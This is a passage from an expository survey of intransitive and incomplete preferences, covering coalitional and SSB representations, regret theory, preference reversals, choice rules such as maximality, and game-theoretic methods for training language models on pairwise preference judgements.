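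The moves can also return the agent to where it started. Suppose it begins with an equal chance of each prize. It strictly prefers to move the probability on b to a, which leaves a two-thirds chance of a and a one-third chance of c. It then strictly prefers to move the probability on c to b, and after that to move a probability of one-third from a to c, which restores the equal chance of each prize.

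Independence makes this unavoidable. The agent's attitude to a change doesn't depend on the rest of the lottery, so a balanced mixture cannot satisfy the agent. The agent's preferences meet every axiom of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem except transitivity, so the problem doesn't come from a discontinuity.

### Acyclic preferences

Strict cycles are impossible if some function u belongs to every coalition. If p ≻ q, then every function in some coalition has a higher expected value under p than under q. Since u is in that coalition, E(u, p) > E(u, q). The expected value of u therefore falls at each step along a chain of strict preferences, so the chain can never return to its first lottery.

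The converse is less obvious. Suppose a complete and continuous agent has strict preferences p₁ ≻ q₁, …, pₙ ≻ qₙ, and that the changes from each q to its p sum to zero under some positive weights. With those weights scaled to sum to one, the mixture of the p's equals the mixture of the q's. By independence, replacing each p with its q, one at a time, makes the mixture strictly worse at every step. The last mixture is the same as the first, so the strict preferences form a cycle. If preferences are acyclic, strictly favourable changes can therefore never cancel. A separating hyperplane then yields a function u that gives every strictly favourable change a positive value. Adding u to every coalition does not change the preferences.

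If an agent violates only transitivity and has no strict cycles, some expected utility maximiser shares all of its strict preferences. The agent differs from that maximiser only in being indifferent between some lotteries where the maximiser has a strict preference.

This result requires acyclicity over all lotteries, which is a stronger condition than acyclicity over sure prizes. Suppose we replace the functions in the previous example with (2, 1, 0), (5, 0, 4) and (0, 6, 3), keeping majority rule. The agent now strictly prefers a to b, b to c and a to c, so its preferences over the sure prizes are transitive. But it strictly prefers each of the following changes:

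- moving 10 percentage points from b to a;
- moving 20 points from a and 10 points from b to c;
- moving 30 points from c, with 10 going to a and 20 to b.

The first change raises expected utility under the first and second functions, the second change raises it under the second and third, and the last change raises it under the first and third. The changes cancel out, so an agent that starts with an equal chance of each prize goes round a cycle of lotteries, strictly preferring each one to the one before.

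### Best prizes and equilibria

With acyclic preferences, any available lottery that maximises the expected value of the shared function u is at least as good as every other available lottery, because the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another only if it has a higher expected value of u. If every lottery over a given set of prizes is available, taking some single prize for sure maximises the expected value of u, so that prize is weakly preferred to every lottery over the set.

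This is easy to prove for transitive preferences. If the agent weakly prefers x to every other prize, we can replace the prizes in any lottery with x one at a time, and each new lottery is at least as good as the last. By transitivity, getting x for certain is at least as good as the original lottery. We cannot chain weak preferences in this way when preferences are only acyclic, and Hara and colleagues report that they could not settle the question without their representation theorem.

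The result extends to restricted sets of lotteries. Every closed set has a best lottery that is not a mixture of others in the set. For example, if the agent can have any lottery over amounts from 0 to 1 with a given mean, at least one best lottery has at most two possible prizes. If the set is also convex, a lottery is best exactly when every coalition contains a function that the lottery maximises over the set.

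The same approach applies to games. In a Nash equilibrium, no player strictly prefers to change strategy, given the strategies of the others. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium when players maximise expected utility and can use mixed strategies, which choose actions at random. Hara and colleagues extend this theorem to players whose preferences are complete, continuous and acyclic and satisfy independence. For each player, they choose a function that belongs to all the player's coalitions. Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium for players who maximise these functions. It is also an equilibrium for the original players, because a player strictly prefers a change only if it raises the expected value of their function.

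This result does not hold in general without acyclicity. A single player who can choose among a, b and c, and has the majority-rule preferences of the first cycle, has no best mixed strategy, so this one-player game has no equilibrium. But Hara (2022) proves in *Coalitional strategic games* that an equilibrium always exists if each player has only two pure strategies, even when preferences are cyclic. Given the others' strategies, a player with two actions can only move probability between them. Independence makes the player's attitude to such a move the same from every starting point, so either one action is best or the player is indifferent among all mixtures.

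*Nash equilibria of games when players’ preferences are quasi‐transitive* gives another set of axioms that guarantees an equilibrium for such players. An earlier theorem by Fishburn and Robert Rosenthal covers players with SSB preferences. Only expected utility maximisers satisfy both the assumptions of that theorem and those of the result by Hara and colleagues.

### Preferences and prices

In experiments, people often choose a lottery with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but set a higher minimum selling price for the second. Economists call this preference reversal. The minimum selling price is the lowest sum above which the agent strictly prefers the money to the lottery.

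If strict preference is transitive, reversals are impossible. Suppose p ≻ q. Then the agent strictly prefers to q every sum that it strictly prefers to p, so the price of p is at least as high as the price of q. Hara and colleagues prove that acyclicity is not enough to rule reversals out. Their construction uses two coalitions, {u, v} and {v, w}. The following version uses amounts from $0 to $100:

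- u is 0 up to $20, rises in a straight line to 1 at $40, and stays at 1;
- v rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at $10, and stays at 1;
- w rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.1 at $10, stays there until $40, then rises in a straight line to 1 at $100.

| Option | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely small prize: 80% chance of $40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Unlikely large prize: 20% chance of $100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
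| $10 for sure | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Both u and v rank the likely prize above the unlikely one, so the agent strictly prefers it. But v and w both rank any sum over $8 higher than the likely prize, so its selling price is only $8. The selling price of the unlikely prize is $24, because u and v both rank sums just over $24 higher than that prize, although w does so only for sums over about $47.

The agent strictly prefers $10 to the likely prize and the likely prize to the unlikely one, but is indifferent between $10 and the unlikely prize. Strict preference is therefore not transitive, but it still has no cycles, because v belongs to both coalitions.

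This example contradicts David Grether and Charles Plott, who studied these reversals in 1979 and thought that anyone who chooses by maximising a preference must put a higher price on the lottery they prefer. It is a counterexample because the agent always has a best option and never strictly prefers less money to more. Experimenters therefore cannot safely infer preferences from prices, even for subjects without strict cycles. But the theorem shows only that intransitivity could explain reversals. Other economists have explained them as violations of independence, and experiments are needed to distinguish the two explanations.

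### Diversification

A risk-averse expected utility maximiser likes to diversify. If it is indifferent among several assets, it weakly prefers any portfolio of them to each asset separately. Without transitivity, this still holds for two assets if all the functions in the coalitions are increasing and concave. If the agent is indifferent between x and y, every coalition contains a function whose expected value is at least as high for y as for x. Because that function is concave, its expected value is also at least as high for any portfolio of the two as for x, so no coalition can veto the portfolio. The same argument applies with x and y reversed.

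Hara and colleagues find a counterexample with three assets that needs only one coalition of two functions. In dollars, we can write the functions as v(s) = s and u(s) = 7s up to $3 and s + 18 above that. The assets are a sure $3, a 5/8 chance of $12 and a 3/8 chance of $24. The third pays only when the second does. The portfolio puts one third of the agent's money in the first asset and two thirds in the third, so it pays $17 with probability 3/8 and $1 otherwise.

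| Asset | Expected u | Expected v |
|---|---|---|
| $3 for sure | 21 | 3 |
| 5/8 chance of $12 | 18.75 | 7.5 |
| 3/8 chance of $24 | 15.75 | 9 |
| Portfolio of the first and third | 17.5 | 7 |

The functions rank the three assets in opposite orders, so the agent is indifferent between any two of them. As the two-asset result requires, it weakly prefers the portfolio to each asset in it, although one of these preferences comes from v and the other from u. But both functions rate the second asset above the portfolio, so the agent strictly prefers the second asset. By continuity, this would still be true if the portfolio included a small share of that asset.

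Transitivity would have prevented this. The agent weakly prefers the portfolio to the first asset and is indifferent between the first and second assets, so transitivity would require it to weakly prefer the portfolio to the second asset. Since the agent has only one coalition, its strict preference is transitive, yet the failure still occurs.

### Without continuity

The general theorem also covers agents with transitive preferences that violate continuity, but it gives little information about their coalitions. In their 2015 draft, Hara and colleagues left open what transitivity adds to the representation when continuity fails, with or without completeness, and they had no conjecture about the answer.

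These agents' preferences have a different kind of representation. Melvin Hausner and James Wendel proved in 1952 that complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence have a lexicographic representation. This is a list of utility functions in order of priority, and the agent prefers whichever of two lotteries has the higher utility on the first function where they differ. With finitely many outcomes, the list is finite. With infinitely many, the list may be infinite, and the utility of a lottery may not be an average of the utilities of its outcomes. If preferences are also incomplete, Hara and colleagues show that a collection of such lists represents them. The agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when p is at least as high as q on every list. McCarthy and colleagues likewise point out that the utilities in a multi-utility representation need not be real numbers.

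The agent that uses the second scale only to break ties can be represented by a list of two functions, and also by coalitions. For each whole number n, let the nth coalition contain every function that adds the second rating to N times the first, where N is at least n. If p has the higher expected first rating, every coalition contains a function with N large enough to rank p higher, whatever the second ratings are. If the first ratings tie, every function ranks by the second. If p has the lower expected first rating, every function in the nth coalition ranks p lower once n is large enough.

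Each of these coalitions contains all the later ones, so any finite number of them share a member. But no function belongs to all of them, because no finite N is at least as large as every n. This is an example of a general result by Hara and colleagues. Without continuity, acyclicity guarantees only that every finite group of coalitions shares a member, so the agent may have no single utility function that agrees with all its strict preferences.

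The draft also left open what quasi-transitivity and acyclicity add when preferences are incomplete, since both proofs rely on completeness. Another open problem was to extend the theory from lotteries to acts whose probabilities the agent does not know. In the version published in 2019, Hara and colleagues add that the theory especially suits decision-makers made up of distinct individuals, whose joint preferences routinely violate transitivity. For a committee, the coalitions can be real groups of people, and the rules that give them vetoes can be written down.

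## What if independence is weakened along with transitivity?

Hara and colleagues' agents can have cyclic preferences, but because they satisfy independence, a cycle over prizes can leave them with no best lottery. Fishburn's theory gives up both transitivity and independence. His agents can have the same cycle over prizes, but if they can choose any lottery over a finite set of prizes, there is at least one lottery to which they don't strictly prefer any other.

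### One number for each pair of lotteries

Expected utility theory gives each lottery its own number. Fishburn's theory gives a number to each pair, using a function φ (phi) such that

p ≻ q exactly when φ(p, q) > 0.

The function is skew-symmetric, meaning φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), so φ(p, p) = 0. It is also bilinear, meaning φ(αp + (1 − α)r, q) = αφ(p, q) + (1 − α)φ(r, q), and similarly for the second lottery. These two properties give skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility theory its name. Fishburn credits Germain Kreweras with first describing the theory in 1961, two decades before Fishburn's own axioms.

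With finitely many prizes, a table of values for pairs of prizes determines φ. The value φ(p, q) is the expected table entry when we draw one prize from p and, independently, one from q.

The simplest table assigns each pair of prizes 1 if the first is better, −1 if it is worse and 0 if they tie. An agent with this table prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better prize. Its preferences over lotteries can cycle even if it ranks the prizes transitively. Suppose there are five prizes, numbered from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

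| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| X | 3 for sure |
| Y | 60% chance of 2, 40% chance of 5 |
| Z | 40% chance of 1, 60% chance of 4 |

X produces a better prize than Y with probability 0.6, Y does better than Z with probability 0.64, and Z does better than X with probability 0.6. The agent therefore strictly prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

*Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* (Nakamura, 2000) sets out the axioms Fishburn used in 1982. These axioms treat any absence of strict preference as indifference, so the agent's preferences are complete by definition.

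- Continuity: if p ≻ q and q ≻ r, the agent is indifferent between q and some mixture of p and r.
- Convexity: if the agent strictly prefers p to q and weakly prefers p to r, it strictly prefers p to any mixture that gives q positive weight. The same holds with all the preferences reversed. If it is indifferent between p and each of q and r, it is indifferent between p and all their mixtures.
- Symmetry: suppose p ≻ q, q ≻ r and p ≻ r, and the agent is indifferent between q and an even mixture of p and r. Then it is indifferent between λp + (1 − λ)r and ½p + ½q exactly when it is indifferent between λr + (1 − λ)p and ½r + ½q.

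Convexity imposes part of what independence requires, but it only compares mixtures with a fixed lottery, whereas independence mixes the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison. Symmetry is harder to interpret. Its first condition means φ(p, q) = φ(q, r), so q lies halfway between p and r, and the axiom then requires the trade-offs near the top to mirror those near the bottom. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, report that Fishburn was unsure whether symmetry was a testable hypothesis or more of a convention.

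The preferences determine φ up to multiplication by a positive number, so ratios between its values are meaningful. For example, if a ≻ b and b ≻ c, and the agent is indifferent between b and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of a and a one-third chance of c, then φ(b, c) is twice φ(a, b), even if the agent strictly prefers c to a.

Later axiomatisations use different conditions. Brandl and Brandt weaken convexity and strengthen the other two axioms. In *Continuous SSB representation of preferences*, Pištěk (2018) gives topological conditions for a continuous φ and uses them to show that an unbeaten lottery exists even for some infinite sets of prizes.

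### Expected utility and weighted utility

Expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q), where u(p) is the expected utility of p. The next simplest case uses two functions, each averaged over the prizes in a lottery:

φ(p, q) = u(p)w(q) − u(q)w(p).

If w is always positive, we can divide by w(p)w(q). The agent then strictly prefers p to q exactly when u(p)/w(p) > u(q)/w(q). Each lottery has a single number again, so the preferences are transitive. This is weighted utility, which the economist Chew Soo Hong proposed in 1983.

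Weighted utility can describe people who make Allais's choices. In the following example, the function w gives the chance of winning nothing twice as much weight as the chance of winning a prize.

| Prize | u | w |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 1 | 1 |
| $3,000 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 2 |

A sure $3,000 has a value of 0.7. An 80% chance of $4,000 has a value of 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, so the agent takes the sure $3,000. If we divide both chances of winning by four, a 25% chance of $3,000 has a value of 0.175/1.75 = 0.10, and a 20% chance of $4,000 has a value of 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. The agent now prefers the chance of $4,000, so its preferences violate independence but not transitivity.

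The two-function form does not guarantee transitivity if w can be negative. In one of Nakamura's examples, the values of (u, w) for three lotteries p, q and r are proportional to (−2, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). Then φ(p, q) = 3, φ(q, r) = 2 and φ(r, p) = 1, so the preferences form a cycle. Nakamura proves that an SSB agent has no strict cycles exactly when φ has the two-function form with w never negative. If, in addition, no lottery is indifferent to every other, the agent's preferences are fully transitive. SSB theory therefore accommodates few agents like Luce's coffee drinker, who have intransitive indifference but no strict cycles.

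### Why independence brings back transitivity

An SSB agent that satisfies independence must be transitive. To see this, we mix p and q with the same third lottery r, giving r a weight of 1 − α. Bilinearity gives

φ(αp + (1 − α)r, αq + (1 − α)r) = α²φ(p, q) + α(1 − α)[φ(p, r) + φ(r, q)],

because the remaining term contains φ(r, r), which is zero. Independence requires this expression to have the same sign as φ(p, q) for every α above zero. As the common part r grows, α approaches zero and the term with α² becomes negligible beside the other. So if p ≻ q, the sum in square brackets cannot be negative, and if p ~ q, it must be zero.

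Now suppose that transitivity failed, with q ≿ r and r ≿ p but p ≻ q.

1. Since q ≿ r and r ≿ p, neither φ(p, r) nor φ(r, q) is positive. But p ≻ q means that their sum is not negative, so both are zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between p and r, and between r and q.
2. We apply the condition for indifference to p and r, with q as the third lottery. It gives φ(p, q) + φ(q, r) = 0.
3. Since φ(q, r) = 0, φ(p, q) must also be zero, which contradicts p ≻ q.

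The agent's preferences then satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and because φ is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant, it must be a positive multiple of u(p) − u(q). An agent with cyclic preferences can therefore satisfy independence or have an SSB function, but not both.

### A cycle with an unbeaten lottery

Suppose φ(a, b) = φ(b, c) = φ(c, a) = 1, so the agent strictly prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Let m be an equal chance of each prize. Then

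φ(m, a) = ⅓φ(a, a) + ⅓φ(b, a) + ⅓φ(c, a) = 0 − ⅓ + ⅓ = 0.

The same calculation gives zero for b and c, and therefore for every lottery over the three, so no lottery beats m. Moving all of b's share of m to a makes no difference to this agent, whereas moving probability from b to a was always an improvement for the majority-rule agent with the same cycle over prizes.

If the preferences in the cycle differ in strength, the unbeaten lottery gives each prize a weight proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. Brandl and Brandt illustrate this with 100 delegates who must choose among four budget proposals.

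| Delegates | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

Let φ(X, Y) be the number of delegates who prefer X to Y, minus the number who prefer Y to X. A beats B by 40, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. The mixture with weights of 1/6 on A, 1/6 on B and 2/3 on C ties with each of these three proposals and beats D by 65, so it is unbeaten. The delegates can carry it out by dividing the money in the same proportions instead of drawing lots.

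Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few mild conditions, any method of combining individual rankings into a transitive group ranking makes one person a dictator. Brandl and Brandt show that if the group can choose mixtures and its preferences need not be transitive, adding up these pairwise margins is the only method that treats everyone equally and satisfies Arrow's other conditions. Their result requires each delegate to prefer the mixture that is more likely to yield the better proposal, regardless of how much better it is.

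Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that every SSB agent with finitely many prizes has an unbeaten lottery. The proof uses a game in which one player picks p, the other picks q, and the second pays the first φ(p, q). By the theorem, there is a value v such that the first player can guarantee receiving at least v and the second can guarantee paying no more than v. Skew-symmetry makes the players' positions identical, so both can guarantee the same amount. Hence v = −v, and v is zero. The first player therefore has a lottery p* with φ(p*, q) ≥ 0 for every q, and this lottery is unbeaten.

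The same argument works for any closed, convex set of lotteries. Hugo Sonnenschein had already proved a more general result in 1971, which requires continuity and convexity but not symmetry. Brandl and Brandt add that choosing unbeaten lotteries is consistent in two ways. An agent that chooses a lottery from a set will also choose it from any convex subset that contains it. For instance, the delegates' choice stays the same if someone withdraws D. An agent that chooses the same lottery from two sets will also choose it from the set of all mixtures of their members.

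One limit of these results is that mixtures must be available. If the agent can only choose a, b or c for sure, then whichever it picks, it strictly prefers one of the other two.

An agent that chooses m will also end up with a prize that is beaten by another option, even though m itself was unbeaten before the draw. If it gets b, for example, it strictly prefers a.

The agent's preference between two prizes can also depend on what else might have happened. It strictly prefers a to b, but

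φ(½a + ½c, ½b + ½c) = ¼[φ(a, b) + φ(a, c) + φ(c, b)] = ¼(1 − 1 − 1) = −¼.

The agent prefers a to b, but it strictly prefers a coin toss between b and c to one between a and c. It compares each possible prize from one lottery with each possible prize from the other, and it prefers b to c and c to a. In this example, it prefers the lottery containing a only when the chance of c, which is the same in both lotteries, is below one third.

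Finally, an unbeaten lottery may not be strictly better than any other lottery, whereas for an expected utility maximiser every best lottery is strictly better than every lottery that is not best. In *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) find that this difference matters for fair division. They consider three people who each get one of three objects by lottery. The first two people rank the objects a, b, c. The third strictly prefers b to a and a to c, but is indifferent between b and c.

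Suppose the third person has an even chance of b or c, and each of the others has a one-half chance of a and a one-quarter chance of each other object. The third person is indifferent between this lottery and every other, so they could take c for sure. The other two could then share a and b, and both would be strictly better off. But the third person would prefer either of the others' new lotteries to c. Becker and colleagues prove that every assignment in this example either leaves someone envious or could be improved for someone without harming anyone else. They also show that this conflict cannot arise if everyone strictly prefers their unbeaten lotteries to all others.

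### Regret

In 1982 David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a theory in which people anticipate how they will feel about the option they turned down. The agent compares two acts state by state, much as the additive difference representation compares options attribute by attribute. For each state s, a skew-symmetric function ψ (psi) assigns a score to getting f(s) when g would have given g(s). The agent strictly prefers f to g when the probability-weighted average of these scores is positive.

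Consider three acts and three equally likely states.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| g | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| h | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose ψ cubes the difference between the two results, so that large differences count disproportionately. Act f does worse than g by 1 in two states and better by 2 in the third. The cubes add up to −1 − 1 + 8 = 6, so the agent strictly prefers f to g. The totals for g against h and for h against f are also 6, so the preferences cycle.

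As with Mr Jones's three properties, giving large differences less weight can reverse the cycle. Fishburn describes four acts that each pay $10,000, $9,000, $8,000 and $7,000 in a rotating order across four equally likely states. Each act pays $1,000 more than the next in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth. Someone who prefers whichever act pays more in most states strictly prefers each act to the next, and the last to the first.

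The obvious objection is that f, g and h all give the same results with the same probabilities. If only an act's possible results and their probabilities matter, g is exactly as good as f, yet the agent strictly prefers f. The agent might even pay to replace g with f, although the exchange only changes which state leads to which result.

A defender of regret theory can reply that the acts differ in what the agent misses out on. Getting 3 when the alternative would have given 1 is a different experience from getting 3 when it would have given 2, and the probabilities of the results leave out this comparison. The reply also explains why the cycle depends on the states. When the results of two acts are independent, no result of one is tied to a particular result of the other, and Brandl and Brandt note that regret theory then coincides with SSB theory, which makes the agent indifferent between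 any two lotteries with the same distribution.

The reply is convincing if the agent will learn what it missed and care about it, but less so if nobody will ever find out which state occurred or if the agent is only advising someone else. The reply also makes the value of an act depend on the alternatives, so a theory of choice between two acts doesn't determine how to choose among three. Loomes and Sugden extend the theory to larger sets of acts in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, and argue that an agent with cyclic pairwise preferences need not go round the cycle forever.

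The rotating acts also show how much of the theory depends on intransitivity. Take any three results x, y and z, and rotate them across three equally likely states as before. Each of the three comparisons has the same total:

ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) + ψ(z, x).

If the total is not zero, the preferences cycle in one direction or the other. A transitive agent must therefore have a total of zero for every x, y and z, which means ψ(x, z) = ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z). If we fix some result o and let u(x) = ψ(x, o), then ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), and the agent maximises expected utility. So with state-by-state comparisons, transitivity rules out anything like weighted utility.

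Sushil Bikhchandani and Uzi Segal claimed in 2011 that the same is true of a much broader class of regret-based preferences, which need not add up scores across states. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, give counterexamples to one of the 2011 paper's supporting propositions, that an agent with transitive and continuous regret-based preferences is always indifferent between acts with the same distribution. These do not by themselves refute the main theorem, which also assumes that the agent prefers more to less, and they do not affect the derivation above, which uses only the additive form.

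### Beliefs without transitivity

Regret theory needs probabilities for states, and the usual way of deriving these from preferences assumes transitivity. Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, do without it. In their model, acts assign a lottery to each state, and the agent has an SSB function φ and a probability measure π. With finitely many states, it strictly prefers f to g exactly when

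π(s₁)φ(f(s₁), g(s₁)) + … + π(sₙ)φ(f(sₙ), g(sₙ)) > 0.

If there is only one state, this is SSB theory. If each act gives a sure result in every state, it is the additive form of regret theory.

Bets with only two possible results show why the agent can have definite probabilities even though its preferences cycle. Suppose one bet pays $100 if event E happens and nothing otherwise, and another does the same for event F. If both events happen or neither does, the bets pay the same amount and the score is zero. The score is φ($100, $0) if only E happens and the negative of that if only F happens. Weighted by probability, the total is φ($100, $0) × [π(E) − π(F)]. The agent therefore strictly prefers the bet on whichever event it thinks more likely, so its preferences over such bets are transitive and any cycle must involve at least three different results.

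Fishburn's axioms for acts with sure results resemble Savage's in most respects, but require only that strict preference never holds in both directions. They determine π uniquely and φ up to a positive factor. *Regret theory under fear of the unknown* (2021) is consistent with this. It restates a later axiomatisation of regret theory that also departs from the usual axioms mainly by weakening transitivity, in this case to a condition called d-transitivity.

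### Planning with SSB functions

An expected utility maximiser can solve a long decision problem backwards, working out the last choice first. An SSB agent can't rely on this method. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent c on heads and a choice between a and b on tails. With the cycle above, the agent will prefer a once the coin has landed tails. But before the toss it prefers the plan to choose b, because it strictly prefers a coin toss between b and c to one between a and c.

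A decision analysis can instead compare complete plans. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences*, a 1987 article, shows that linear programming can find optimal choices once the decision is written as a table. For an ordinary SSB function over finitely many prizes, for example, the program finds probabilities that add up to 1 and give a score of at least zero against every prize.

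The table quickly becomes too large for problems with many steps. But if we fix the second lottery q, φ(p, q) is an ordinary expected utility function of p, in which each prize a has utility φ(a, q), so standard planning methods can find the best reply to any fixed plan. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues use a double oracle algorithm for planning problems with a limited number of steps in *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*. The algorithm starts with a few plans, finds the unbeaten mixture of them, adds a plan that beats the mixture, and repeats until no such plan exists. The optimal plan may involve randomising. They tried the method on a television contest.

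In reinforcement learning, the agent must also learn what its actions lead to. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016) adapts fictitious play, in which each new policy is a best reply to the average of the earlier ones. In the cycle over a, b and c, the best reply keeps changing from one prize to another, but the average approaches the equal mixture. The paper proves that its algorithm converges to a policy as close to optimal as desired.

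### Training language models on pairwise preferences

Developers often train language models on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. The standard Bradley-Terry model gives each response y a reward r(y) and makes the probability of preferring y to y′ depend only on r(y) − r(y′). It therefore cannot represent a cycle of responses in which each is more likely than not to be preferred to the next.

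Game-theoretic methods work directly with the probability P(y, y′) that a judge prefers y to y′. Since P(y, y′) and P(y′, y) add to 1, subtracting ½ from P gives a skew-symmetric function. For any prompt, a language model is a lottery over responses. Averaging P − ½ over the responses of two models gives an SSB function, and the unbeaten lottery is a model that wins at least half the time against any other. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) calls this lottery the Minimax Winner and traces it to Kreweras and Fishburn, among others.

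Corby Rosset and colleagues introduced Direct Nash Optimization in 2024. In each round, the reward for a response is its chance of beating a response from the current model. Fixing the opponent in this way again turns the SSB function into an ordinary utility function. In theory, the average of the models from successive rounds approaches the unbeaten model.

In the simpler, practical version, another language model rates several responses to each prompt, and training pushes the model towards the higher-rated response in pairs with very different ratings. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct.

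These gains are weak evidence for dropping transitivity. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was both the annotator and judge. Tsai and colleagues point out that the theoretical guarantees do not apply to the practical version. More importantly, the annotator gives each response a number, so the preferences from one set of ratings are always transitive and cannot form cycles.

Other methods are designed to represent cycles explicitly. The General Preference Model represents each response by one or more pairs of numbers. If y has the pair (u, w) and y′ has the corresponding pair (u′, w′), the two pairs contribute uw′ − u′w to the score of y against y′. This is the two-function form from weighted utility, without the requirement that w be positive. The full score is a weighted sum of these contributions.

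Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show that this model can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. If the model describes each response with a single pair of numbers, the responses are points on a circle, because the model scales each description to length 1. Each response beats those less than half a turn away in one direction, so everything it beats lies within a half-circle, and responses within a half-circle can't form a cycle. More pairs help, but for any fixed number of pairs, some cycle is too complex for the model to represent together with a response that beats all its members.

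They solve this by adding an ordinary reward difference to the cyclic score. Any skew-symmetric table can be split into these two parts. The reward for each option is its average score against all the options, including itself, and the cyclic part is what remains. For the four budget proposals, the rewards are 27.5 for A, −10 for B, 20 for C and −37.5 for D. Choosing by reward alone would select A, although C beats A and has the largest share of the unbeaten mixture. Huang and colleagues begin training with the reward part and gradually add the cyclic part. Their preference model improves modestly on earlier ones. One version gains 1.23 percentage points on RewardBench 2, which tests how well such models judge responses.

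*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its method reaches a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 41.9% for reinforcement learning with a Bradley-Terry reward. The method uses the General Preference Model with three pairs of numbers, but it also rescales each pair's contribution and adjusts the pairs' weights if one starts to dominate. In two older training methods, replacing Bradley-Terry with the General Preference Model lowered the length-adjusted win rate at both model sizes reported. The improvement therefore seems to come more from balancing several aspects of quality than from allowing cycles.

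*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) sets up the same preference game for image generators, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Because of the penalty, the equilibrium may not be exactly the unbeaten lottery. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) considers systems that search for the unbeaten lottery among responses sampled from an existing model. It argues that no algorithm can come close to that lottery if the estimated preferences are too inaccurate, or if the existing model rarely produces the responses that make up the lottery.

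## How can an agent choose when its preferences do not single out a best option?

An expected utility maximiser chooses the available option with the highest expected utility. An agent with incomplete or intransitive preferences may have no option that it ranks at least as high as all the others, so it needs a further rule for which options it may choose. The rules discussed here apply to single choices, and sequences of choices raise additional problems.

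### Optimal, maximal and strongly maximal options

An option is optimal if the agent weakly prefers it to every other available option. If the agent with two scales must choose between A = (4, 0) and B = (0, 4), neither is optimal. Bradley concludes that optimality is too strict a rule, because an agent that can't compare two options should normally be free to take either.

An option is maximal if the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it. A and B are both maximal. If A+ = (5, 1) becomes available, A is no longer maximal but B still is. If the agent were indifferent between A and B and its preferences were transitive, it would have to reject B as well. Seamus Bradley notes in *Pick the sugar* that many people accept the principle that every maximal option is permissible, but he rejects it because of what it allows in sequences of choices.

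Richard Bradley objects to maximality for a different reason, which applies to agents whose preferences are Suzumura consistent but not transitive. In his example, a teacher with one prize to give ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol, but leaves Ann and Carol unranked. Ann and Carol are both maximal, so either may get the prize. Bob may not, because the teacher ranks Ann above him, even though the teacher ranks him equal to Carol. Bradley thinks that if an agent ranks two options equally, it should allow both or neither.

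Under his alternative, strong maximality, the agent first removes every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then removes any option if it is indifferent between that option and one already removed, and repeats this step until no more can be removed. Removing Bob therefore also removes Carol, which leaves only Ann. This result can't be inferred from the teacher's choices between pairs, because Carol is a permissible choice against Ann alone and against Bob alone, but not against both together.

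Each rule can leave the agent with nothing to choose. Bradley identifies the exact conditions under which a rule leaves at least one option in every finite set.

| Rule | Preferences must be |
|---|---|
| Optimality | Complete and acyclic |
| Maximality | Acyclic |
| Strong maximality | Suzumura consistent |

Strong maximality needs Suzumura consistency because, without it, the agent may have to remove every option. Suppose that the available options form a cycle X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ ≻ X₁. The agent removes X₁ because it strictly prefers Xₙ. It must then remove X₂, because it either strictly prefers X₁ to X₂ or is indifferent between them. The same reasoning applies to each remaining option in turn.

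Conversely, if preferences are Suzumura consistent, they have a completion. The options at the top of a completion always survive. A completion keeps every strict preference and every indifference, so no available option is strictly preferred to them, and any option that a chain of indifference links to them is also at the top. The survivors are exactly the options that some completion of the agent's preferences over the available set puts at the top.

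The coffee drinker's preferences are not Suzumura consistent. Of the cups with 0, 0.6 and 1.2 grams of sugar, maximality permits the first two, since the drinker's only strict preference is for the first over the third. Strong maximality removes the third cup, then the second, then the first. Bradley considers the objection that his rule indirectly reintroduces transitive indifference, and replies that the elimination procedure never assumes it. The objection still seems right in the drinker's case. The rule makes sense when indifference means that two options are exactly equal, but not when it means that the agent can't notice a difference.

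For agents with transitive preferences, maximality and strong maximality permit the same options.

### Options that are best under some utility function

Heller's justifiable choice rule permits an option exactly when it is best under at least one admissible utility function. For the agent with two scales, these functions weight the first scale by λ and the second by 1 − λ.

Suppose the agent can choose A, B or C = (1.5, 1.5). It has a preferential gap between each pair, so all three options are maximal. Their utilities are 4λ, 4 − 4λ and 1.5. Whatever λ is, A or B has a utility of at least 2, so C is never best.

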